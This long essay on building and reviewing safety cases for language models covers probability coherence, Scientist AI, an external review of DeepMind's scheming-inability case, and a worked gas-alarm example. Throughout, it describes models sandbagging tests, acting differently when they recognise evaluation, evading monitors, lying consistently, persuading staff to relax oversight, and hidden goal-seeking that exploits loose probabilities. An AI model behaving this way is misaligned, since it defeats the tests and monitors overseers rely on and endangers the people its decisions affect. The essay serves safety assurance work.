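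The unit of measurement is also unclear, because 2.8 per cent of 200 tenders is 5.6, which is not a whole number. If the trial had counted the tenders on which reviewers disagreed, even five disagreements would give a 95 per cent upper bound of 5.2 per cent, just above the limit. The publisher's claim in the first section avoids both problems by stating what counts as one decision and which quantity the tolerance applies to.

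Agreement between reviewers also differs from coherence. GPT-4o could agree with its human partner on every tender when asked whether the bid meets the requirements, and still contradict itself when asked whether the bid fails them. The marginal-risk pattern does include the stability of answers when testers rephrase the question or change its format, which is closer to a measure of coherence. A developer could turn this into a coherence test by adding negations and other logically related statements.

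### Three places for a coherence claim

A developer making a trustworthiness argument might use a model's predictions about its own behaviour as evidence. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.02 that it would switch off a monitoring tool to finish a task, and 0.90 that it would leave the tool on. The second answer implies a 0.10 chance of switching it off, five times the first. The incoherence level is 0.04, so the answers would pass with a tolerance of 0.05. Predictions about rare behaviour therefore need a much tighter tolerance. Even perfect coherence would be weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a model can lie consistently.

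The case for a coherence claim is stronger when the model is a component that supplies probabilities for a decision, as in the publisher's and the hospital's software, because the loss bound from the theory section applies directly.

An AI component often comes from another company. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine a fictional robot manufacturer that wants to use an AI coding agent. They conclude that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could use as a basis for their own, but that developers of the most capable models do not currently provide one. A hospital that buys a model therefore has to produce its own evidence of coherence. Even if the developer provided a safety case, the hospital would still need evidence for its own prompts and event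 set.

Developers also use models to judge other evidence, such as another model's answers. Suppose a grader reads 1,000 answers and gives each a probability below 0.5 of being harmful. The developer reports an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the rate of harmful answers. If the developer instead asks whether each answer is harmless, the same grader gives 20 of them a probability below 0.5. Counting those 20 as harmful raises the bound to about 2.9 per cent. The grader's inconsistency therefore affects a safety claim about a different model, and a reviewer who looked only at the final count would not see it.

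### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the proposal that comes closest to needing a bound on incoherence. It comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, would estimate the probability that statements are true without pursuing goals of its own.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on text rewritten to show who asserted what. The training data would contain "this newspaper reported that the plant will close" rather than "the plant will close", because it is a fact that the newspaper reported this even if the report is false. Separate latent variables, which nobody observes directly, represent whether the reported claims are true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the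 data and the initial assumptions by Bayes' rule.

All these target probabilities come from a single distribution, so a Predictor that matched them exactly would have an incoherence level of zero. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves convergence for observable statements, and assumes enough computation. Users will mostly ask about statements like "the plant will close", which may be latent, rather than observable ones like "a newspaper reported the closure". A safety case for a trained Predictor would therefore need a measured bound on incoherence for both kinds of statement.

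According to Potash, the training objective also penalises inconsistent probabilities among the latent statements. The Predictor can answer a question directly or average its answers over possible explanations that another component, the Explainer, proposes. The designers introduced the averaging partly because they expect direct answers to be "potentially incoherent".

Averaging doesn't guarantee coherence, because the result can depend on which explanations are averaged over. Suppose the Predictor gives a plant a 0.31 chance of closing when it averages over whether the newspaper is careful, and a 0.40 chance when it averages over whether the company is short of cash. The two answers have an incoherence level of 0.045. The averages will agree if the training works, but somebody has to test whether they do.

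Averaging may not improve accuracy either. In the seven ordinary models that Potash tested, the assembled answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model. None of these models had LawZero's training, so the result is little evidence of how a trained Predictor would perform. But it is a reason to doubt that averaging would correct the errors of existing models if someone built a similar system from them.

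LawZero's designers also want a single correct probability for each question for a safety reason. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that if several answers were equally valid, a hidden goal-seeking process inside the model could choose among them to influence events, for example by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. Any tolerance above zero could allow this. With ε = 0.05, the credences for two wordings of the same statement can differ by up to 0.1, and a process that could exploit this difference would do so where a threshold is close and the stakes are high. The loss bound for a single decision would still hold, but an exceedance rate averaged over ordinary decisions would be poor evidence about the decisions that such a process would target.

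A coherence test would miss one form of this freedom. The probability of an event given a condition is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition contradicts itself, both probabilities are zero, and any answer fits. A bettor can't profit from a bad answer because a bet that depends on an impossible condition is always called off. The remedy in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is to make sure that nobody asks the system inconsistent questions, and a safety case would need evidence that the software prevents them.

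### Six reviewers and DeepMind's case

Six external reviewers with experience in safety assurance, machine learning and AI governance examined DeepMind's safety case, which rests mainly on tests. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Their only contact with DeepMind was some clarification of the top claim before they began and a chance for the company to comment on a draft. DeepMind's description of the system and its risks was so limited that the reviewers had to construct much of it themselves.

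The reviewers praise the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and they think its gaps are typical of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind used it to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or wrote it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

#### Undefined terms

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case, and in another paper it left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers argue that nobody can review a case without knowing which property it is meant to establish, so they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

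The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital over $460 million within 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. Neither incident involved stealth, which weakens DeepMind's inference that a model would need exceptional stealth to do as much damage.

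This criticism applies even to a coherence claim with a numerical ε if the developer doesn't state how bad a wrong decision would be.

#### Missing steps in the argument

The reviewers found no side-claims to justify the steps of DeepMind's argument. In several places, DeepMind cited evidence for a claim without explaining why it was relevant. For example, it claimed that its tests reflected the stealth a scheming model would need in the real world, and cited the tests themselves as evidence. The publisher would make the same mistake if it cited 3,000 clean decisions as evidence that its event set is complete.

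The reviewers also objected to DeepMind's argument that the model is safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. A model without situational awareness could still receive the information it needs in its prompt, and a model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommend requiring the developer to show that the model lacks both. A developer might similarly argue that contradictions are harmless because either the model rarely produces them or a person will catch them. If the person sees only the model's final recommendation, they can't be relied on to catch contradictions, so the argument depends entirely on the model rarely producing them.

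#### Tests that repeat one another

In nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They found that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim, one where the model had to cover its tracks and one where it had to evade a monitor.

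Coherence tests could easily have the same weakness. A developer who checks ten phrasings of a statement against ten phrasings of its negation can report 100 comparisons, but they all test negation. They would not reveal that the model gives two mutually exclusive events a higher total probability than their union. A safety case should report how many logical relations the tests cover as well as how many questions they contain.

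#### Strong support for a narrow claim

The reviewers weighed the test results for each branch of the argument using a likelihood comparison like the one in the previous section. They gave verbal ratings rather than numerical ones because they thought numerical estimates were too subjective and the tests were too dependent on one another. The two reviewers who did this found the process valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful.

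| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situational awareness these tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The support weakens because DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself. In deployment, the model works with other software that assembles its prompts, stores its memory and gives it tools. The reviewers described such a system as having eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered one of them. Stored memory could let awareness build up over many sessions, but the tests covered single sessions. A series of actions that each look harmless could also achieve something a monitor would have stopped if it were done in a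 single step.

A coherence test has the same limit. The hospital's test could strongly support a claim about live decisions only if it included the hospital's prompt templates, patient records and search tools.

#### What a test can reveal about a model

DeepMind acknowledged that a model could deliberately fail tests of a dangerous ability it has, which researchers call sandbagging, but the reviewers objected that DeepMind took no measures to rule this out. This objection is harder to answer for DeepMind than for a developer claiming that a model's beliefs are coherent, because DeepMind claims that the ability is absent but its tests record only behaviour.

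A coherence claim is about the numbers the model returns, so a contradiction in a log is direct evidence against it, with no need to infer hidden abilities. Sandbagging could still matter if a model recognised test questions and answered them more carefully than real ones. The developer can reduce this risk by drawing test questions at random from live use and asking related questions in separate sessions, where the model can't compare its answers.

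#### When the case expires

DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors of the model within four months. The reviewers criticise this limit because it isn't tied to anything measurable, and because the case relies on the model lacking abilities that developers spend those months improving. For example, situational awareness makes a model a better assistant, so commercial pressure works against the safety claim. Customers also want coherence, which helps a coherence claim. But further training can reduce coherence, so the claim should lapse with each new version of the model or the prompt, whatever the date.

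### Tests at deployment and the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues have a more fundamental objection. In their view, most AI safety cases are based on developers not finding problems with a system at the point of release. Engineers test aircraft engines, for example against bird strikes, but those tests are one step among many, and an engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design. A safety case in such an industry starts when the system is being developed and continues until it is withdrawn from use.

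Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, but add that developers could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. In a later set of open problems, Hilton and colleagues discuss a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and ask how far current training methods encourage deception. Feakins and colleagues object that separate cases split up stages that affect one another.

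Some separation is unavoidable, because a developer must decide whether to start training before there is a model to test. The objection is stronger against a deployment case that ignores what happened earlier. If a developer trained a model with a penalty for contradictions, anyone reviewing the final test needs to know which questions the penalty covered and whether the developer also scored accuracy during training.

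Other evidence supports the critics' view that current practice is narrow. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10 per cent of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and management decisions after release. The reviewers of DeepMind's case argue that tests of a product can't justify deployment without evidence about the organisation behind it. They would want to know how it controls changes between versions, who protects the test software from tampering, who can veto a release and whether the safety staff are competent.

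One alternative is the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", which Habli and colleagues at the University of York published in 2025. Habli also co-wrote the critique with two others. In a BIG argument, claims about a model are part of a wider case about the whole system and the setting in which people use it. A claim about coherence would be a subclaim under a claim about a specific hazard, such as an unsafe drug order reaching a patient unchecked.

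A system's design can provide stronger evidence of coherence than tests can. If the publisher's software always calculates the probability of a claim's negation by subtracting the claim's probability from 1, inspecting the code can rule out contradictions between those two probabilities in every decision. Even 3,000 test decisions with no exceedances would not rule out a small exceedance rate.

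## A worked argument with the challenges a reviewer would raise

Suppose a company runs 30 compressor stations, which push natural gas along a pipeline. Their detectors raise about 3,000 low-level gas alarms a year, most of them false. For each alarm, a language model reads the detector's history, the weather and the maintenance log. It then outputs the probability of a real leak, and it is instructed to recommend shutting the station down if that probability is at least 0.1. The operator on duty normally follows the recommendation. At high gas concentrations, a hard-wired trip shuts the station down regardless of the model's output.

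The company, the system and all its figures and test results are invented. The argument draws on the theory, statistics and industrial practice in earlier sections, but doesn't reproduce a published safety case.

### The argument before the review

The threshold and the tolerance both come from the cost of a wrong decision. A needless shutdown costs £20,000. Failing to shut down for a real leak costs £180,000 on average. This figure gives extra weight to injuries and deaths because ALARP requires a bias towards safety. Shutting down is worthwhile if the probability of a leak is at least 20,000 / (20,000 + 180,000), or 0.1. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to judge whether a model's choices fit its stated probabilities.

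The loss bound from the theory section implies that an incoherence level of ε can cost the company at most ε × £200,000 in one decision. The company will accept a loss of £4,000, about what it pays to send a repair crew to a station, so ε can be at most 0.02.

The event set has four statements: the alarm comes from a real leak, it doesn't come from a real leak, it comes from a faulty detector, and it comes from a harmless source such as planned venting. With two wordings of each, that makes eight questions. The argument then needs six claims:

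| Claim | Evidence | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard link: a contradiction does harm only by changing the recommendation | Hazard analysis of the stations | The model recommends shutdown exactly when its stated probability is at least 0.1 |
| Event set: the eight questions cover every relation that could change the recommendation | Engineers' review of past alarms and of the prompts | No other question to the model bears on the same decision |
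| Tolerance: ε = 0.02 keeps the loss in one decision within £4,000 | Records of what shutdowns and leaks cost | The costs are right and the threshold follows from them |
| Exceedance rate: the level is above 0.02 for at most 0.1 per cent of alarms, with 95 per cent confidence | No exceedance in 3,000 past alarms | The alarms are independent and resemble future ones, nobody tuned the model on them, and the system stays the same |
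| No further practicable reduction | A list of remedies with their costs and benefits | The list is complete, and no established practice does better |
| Monitoring: the company will notice if the rate rises | A log of the level for every alarm | The log is correct, and somebody acts on it |

The clean test is a generous assumption, given the contradictions that controlled tests have found in current models.

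For the fifth claim, the company has to go through the remedies it could still adopt. The cheapest is a software gate that puts all eight questions to the model for every alarm and recommends shutdown if the incoherence level is above 0.02. An exceedance could otherwise hide a leak and cost £180,000, but with the gate it can at worst cause a needless shutdown. The extra queries cost less than £1,000 a year, so the company has to install the gate.

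Two kinds of loss remain. When the level is within tolerance, a contradiction can change the recommendation only if the model's probability is between 0.08 and 0.12. This was so for 60 of the 3,000 test alarms, which gives an upper bound of 2.5 per cent. Each of these alarms can lose at most £4,000, or £100 when averaged over all alarms. Exceedances add at most 0.1 per cent of £20,000, or £20. The top claim is therefore:

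> When the model advises on low-level alarms at these stations, contradictions among its probabilities cost at most £120 per alarm on average, and no reasonably practicable measure would reduce that cost further.

The bounds on the two shares each have 95 per cent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence. This confidence level accounts only for sampling error.

The company also has to compare the risk of death with HSE's limits. A station has about 100 alarms a year, of which at most 2.5 are close to the threshold. If the nearest coherent probabilities are accurate, fewer than 12 per cent of the alarms that the software wrongly dismisses are real leaks, which makes at most 0.3 missed leaks a year. If one missed leak in 10,000 kills a given worker on site, that worker's annual risk of death is about 1 in 33,000. This risk is in HSE's tolerable region, so the company must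 also show that the risk is ALARP.

The main remedy left is to retrain the model, which would cost £400,000 a year. In the test, another wording would have reversed the recommendation for 12 alarms, with an average loss of £1,000 each. That suggests an actual loss of about £12,000 a year, far below the upper bound. Retraining would cost about 33 times as much as it could save, or 11 times as much if the true loss were three times the estimate, so the company rejects it as grossly disproportionate.

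The company monitors the gate's log and reopens the safety case if there are two or more exceedances in a month, because that should happen only about once in three years if the true rate is 0.1 per cent. If the rate rose to 1 per cent, it would happen in 71 per cent of months.

A reviewer now looks for defeaters. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two reviewers each went through every element of one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. Reviewers using the same method here would soon reach the side-claim in the first row of the table.

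### Stated probabilities may not drive the action

The only evidence that the model recommends shutdown at 0.1 is that its instructions tell it to. If it states 0.15 and recommends carrying on, something other than the stated number determined its recommendation. In that case, bounding the contradictions among its stated numbers does little to limit the harm. If this happened in 1 per cent of alarms and there was a leak each time, the loss would average £1,800 per alarm, 15 times the bound in the top claim.

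This objection touches on a dispute about whether language models have beliefs at all. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that their behaviour comes partly from processing internal representations, not only from memorisation and table look-up. He presents this as groundwork for deciding whether models have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, reports that larger models' answers pass consistency checks more often, and treats this as support for attributing beliefs to them. But a model could give consistent answers and still not act on them.

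A more useful test for a safety case comes from a school of philosophy that *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) calls interpretationism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder tested how well this kind of assumption predicts what models do, without taking a side on the philosophy. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes/no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the outputs and used it to try to predict the others.

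For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A single stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the best models' predictability. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended on how the experimenters presented the problem. For example, they often required a higher probability before acting when the action was described as a bet.

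These results support using stated probabilities, but a good ranking is not enough for the gas company, because a model could rank every alarm correctly and still start recommending shutdown at 0.2 instead of 0.1. Smolin and Wilder looked for such shifts at several thresholds, including 10 per cent, and found that GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared, switched closest to the instructed thresholds. This result does not bound how often a recommendation departs from the stated probability.

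An earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), found that models' stated probabilities leave out information the models use. Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. If the probability reflected everything the model had used, also knowing the diagnosis shouldn't improve a prediction of the patient's true condition. Their statistical test found that it did in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the diagnosis reduced the squared error of a prediction by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The equivalent finding for gas alarms would be that, among alarms the model gave a probability of 0.07, those for which it recommended shutdown were more often real leaks.

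The same study compared this test with a check on coherence, and models that did well on one didn't necessarily do well on the other. So a low incoherence level is no evidence that the probabilities guide decisions.

Small models do much worse, which matters if the stations run the model on their own computers. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues gave six small models cases from 20 datasets, along with the penalties for acting wrongly and for failing to act. When asked for just a probability and a decision, every model contradicted its stated probability in a quarter to a half of its decisions. Reasoning step by step reduced this to 5 to 8 per cent for three of the larger models. The penalties also changed the stated probabilities, although they are not evidence about what will happen. Without step-by-step reasoning, the typical shift beyond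 random variation was 0.16 to 0.24, at least eight times the gas company's tolerance. If the live prompt includes the penalties, a coherence test that omits them would miss this shift.

Actions can also change while the stated beliefs stay the same. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points to ask which move it preferred and what it believed about the grid. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in the correctness of any of its six reports about the current state. In three cases, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the wall blocked its way.

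In the grid task, the model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through its reasoning. A gas model that states its probability at the end may therefore be fitting the number to a recommendation it has already chosen. If so, agreement between the two wouldn't show that the probability determined the recommendation. But the grid task is simple and artificial, and the result covers only one model.

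The company's best reply is to change the design. The model should state only the probability, in response to a prompt that doesn't mention costs, and ordinary software should compare that number with 0.1. The stated probability then determines the recommendation, which an engineer can confirm by reading the code. The claim now covers only the numbers the software receives, and no longer what the model believes.

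Some doubts remain after this change. The number may omit information that the model would have used in its own recommendation, so the new design could miss leaks that the old one caught. The company can check for this using past alarms, whose causes repair crews have since confirmed. If the model also writes an explanation, an operator might follow the explanation instead of the software, so the company should remove it or test its effect. The medical study also acknowledges that tests of this kind can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model. A model that consistently understated the risk of a leak would pass every coherence check.

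There is also no single belief for the tests to find. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each attempt. About half the variation in those probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. This is another reason for the gate to include the probability the software acted on.

### The event set omits relations that matter

The eight questions concern one alarm, but gas from a leak can drift past two detectors. Suppose two neighbouring detectors go off and the model gives each a 0.08 probability of a leak nearby. Both probabilities are below the threshold, so the station keeps running. But the model gives a probability of 0.25 that there is a leak near at least one of the two detectors. That probability can't exceed the sum of the other two, 0.16, so the incoherence level is 0.03. The gate misses this because it doesn't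 include the question about both detectors together.

Omitting that question would matter even if the model were coherent. Two separate probabilities of 0.08 are compatible with a 0.16 probability of a leak somewhere, which is enough to justify shutting down the whole station.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect with two shares. Adding questions that involved both shares raised the average incoherence level by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average level in their basic test. Describing both shares in the prompt made the answers less coherent even when each question was about only one of them. A reviewer could sustain this defeater with a single pair of past alarms like the one above.

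The company should add two statements, that there is a leak near the neighbouring detector and that there is a leak near either detector, which brings the list to 12 questions. When both detectors go off, the software should act on the probability of a leak near either one. Engineers can look for other missing relations by going through past leaks and asking which statements would have changed the decision in each case.

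Automated search may also help. Dragonevskiy trained a small network to bet against a model, without labelling which bets were sound. The network learned to put about 75 per cent of its stakes on genuine contradictions, up from about half. But he had supplied the candidate bets, half of them decoys, so the network only chose among relations that somebody had already thought of. The model could still violate a relation that nobody has listed, and no number of clean tests on the 12 questions makes that less likely.

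### The model may recognise a test

A model that answers more carefully when it recognises a test could pass the test on past alarms but contradict itself on live ones. It might recognise the test from last year's dates or from a series of slightly different questions about the same alarm.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most capable models often recognise when they are being evaluated, and provide a tool for measuring how recognisable a given test is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a distinction between test prompts and deployment prompts in the internal activations of all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model so often said it was being tested.

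It is less clear whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability (2026)* suggests treating test awareness as several partly related phenomena instead of a single property. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)*, Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers. Knowledge of tests acquired in training may also make a model behave more safely without any mention of a test in its reasoning, so searching the reasoning for such remarks is not enough.

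*SayDo (2026)* provides the evidence closest to the gas stations. It tests models on physically hazardous tasks, in conversation and in control of a simulated robot. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of robot-control episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, because the episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, but it poured the liquid anyway.

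None of these sources measured coherence, so they don't show whether a model's probabilities would become more consistent if it recognised a test. The company can largely avoid the question by collecting its evidence from live alarms. In a year-long trial, the model would receive every alarm as it happened, while operators made their decisions without using the model.

The extra questions could still look different from the real one. To prevent this, the software can draw the wording of the real question at random from the same list and send each question in a separate session. The model then has no obvious way to tell which answer counts. A trial is also unlikely to include a major emergency, and the model might behave differently when its prompt describes one.

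### The model learned to pass the checks

Suppose the developer trained the model to avoid contradictions on the same eight questions. The model could then pass by responding to every alarm with probabilities of 0.05 for a leak, 0.95 for no leak, 0.80 for a faulty detector and 0.15 for a harmless source. These answers are coherent, but the station would never shut down on the model's advice.

Training on one kind of check may also do little to improve coherence on others. The simulated bettor that Dragonevskiy used in training covered only negations and changes of format. In his first training experiment, the trained models were no more coherent on statements of the form "A and B" than the untrained model, with mean incoherence of about 0.07 for both. In the second experiment, however, mean incoherence on chains of comparisons fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, although the training didn't cover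 those either.

Training a model to follow its own probabilities has a similar limit. In tests of small models by Yamin and colleagues, three fine-tuned models that reasoned step by step misapplied the costs in fewer than 2 per cent of cases when the problem had a familiar form. When the problem used a kind of payoff absent from training, two of these three and one other model did worse than they had before fine-tuning.

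To support the defeater, a reviewer would look for the test questions in the training data or check whether the exceedance rate is higher with new wordings. The company can reply by having an outside team write further wordings and relations without showing them to the developer. The company should also compare the model's probabilities with the causes that repair crews later confirmed, which would reveal a model that always outputs 0.05.

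A company that bought the model may not be able to inspect the training data. It can still test the model for narrow learning, but it can't rule out that the vendor trained the model on similar questions.

### The tolerance came after the results

A reviewer might discover that an early draft set ε at 0.01, and that 40 of the 3,000 test alarms exceeded that value but none exceeded 0.02. The repair crew's £4,000 would then look like a justification that somebody found after raising ε.

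The main problem is that an ε set from the sample describes what the model can achieve, when it is supposed to describe what the company can tolerate. A worse model would have received a looser tolerance and also passed. The statistical problem is smaller. Even if the developer had set ε at the highest level in the sample, the chance that more than 0.1 per cent of future alarms would exceed it would still be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The guarantee does fail, however, if the developer tries several combinations of ε and q and reports the most flattering one.

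Dated drafts, emails and test logs would show when the developer chose ε. The company's best reply is to start again. People responsible for safety at the stations, not the model's developer, should set the acceptable loss. Before the live trial starts, they should file ε, q, the event set and the pass criterion with an outside body that can confirm the date.

Cost estimates with an early date can still be wrong, so the reviewer should ask how the conclusion changes if the cost of a missed leak doubles. If a missed leak really costs £380,000, the threshold should be 0.05, and ε would have to be 0.01 to keep the loss within £4,000. The company would then need a new count of exceedances at the lower tolerance, and the early draft suggests that the model would fail.

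### The lines of evidence share a flaw

The company can now cite the test on past alarms, the live trial and the gate's log. If all three use the same software to ask the questions and read the answers, they are much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

Suppose a programmer wrote the software to fill in a missing "no leak" answer by subtracting the "leak" answer from 1, and a fault makes it do this every time. The two numbers would then always add up to 1, so neither the test nor the gate would detect a negation error, and the log would show none.

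Faults like this happen in practice. Besides the Cyrillic letter, Dragonevskiy reports two more in his own measurements. In one, he was reading the probability from the first token of the answer, but the template for a reasoning mode had used up that token. In the other, answers in a numbered-choice format barely correlated with those in the other two formats and flipped when he added an irrelevant introduction. He found both, like the Cyrillic letter, only by comparing formats.

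Feeding the software known contradictions would expose this fault. To guard against other faults, the company should commission a second test from a laboratory with its own questions and software. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach, and a second test would provide one.

Both tests would still examine the same model and rely on the company's description of what happens at a station. If that description leaves out an important kind of alarm, neither test will cover it.

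### The argument after the challenges

The company changes the design, adds the missing questions and runs the trial for a year. Among 3,000 live alarms, five have an incoherence level above 0.02, which gives an upper bound of 0.35 per cent. The claim of 0.1 per cent fails, and the company has to replace it:

| Claim | Outcome | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard link | Narrowed | Software, not the model, compares the stated probability with 0.1 |
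| Event set | Narrowed | The claim covers 12 listed questions, not every relation that could matter |
| Tolerance | Survives | ε is still 0.02, set by the stations' safety staff before the trial |
| Exceedance rate | Weakened | At most 0.35 per cent of live alarms, with 95 per cent confidence |
| No further practicable reduction | Survives for now | The company reviews the remedies every year and after each change |
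| Monitoring | Revised | Four exceedances in a month reopen the safety case |

The old trigger of two exceedances would now go off about one month in five even if the rate stayed at 0.35 per cent. At that rate, four or more exceedances in a month should happen by chance only about once in seven years.

Exceedances now add at most 0.35 per cent of £20,000, or £70 per alarm. If the share of alarms near the threshold is the same as before, the total is £170:

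> When software at these stations applies the threshold to the model's stated probabilities, contradictions among its answers to the 12 listed questions cost at most £170 per alarm on average, and no measure now known to be reasonably practicable would reduce that cost.

The new top claim allows a higher loss than the old one, but it has much better support. It does not cover what the model believes, or contradictions with statements outside the list.

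The decision-maker still has to accept several doubts. A relation that nobody has listed may matter, and the model may behave differently in an emergency that the trial didn't include. The vendor may have trained the model on similar checks. The two tests may rest on the same mistaken assumptions about how the stations work. The model may also consistently understate the risk of a leak, which only the evidence on accuracy can reveal.

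As a rough calculation, suppose the decision-maker thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and that, if it is, 5 per cent of alarms will have a large contradiction that the gate misses. If every such contradiction hid a leak, these doubts would add 0.05 × 0.05 × £180,000, or £450, to the expected loss per alarm, which is more than twice the bound in the top claim. Together with that bound, the total is £620 per alarm, still small compared with the £19,000 per alarm that shutting down every time would cost if 95 per cent of alarms are false. But this comparison covers only the losses from contradictions, and the company needs a separate estimate of how many leaks a perfectly coherent model would miss.

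All these figures depend on the hard-wired trip, which limits the average cost of a missed leak to £180,000 by shutting the station down if gas keeps building up. At a station without a trip, a missed leak could destroy the site, so the company would have to recalculate the threshold and the tolerance, and the decision-maker would have much less reason to accept the same doubts.
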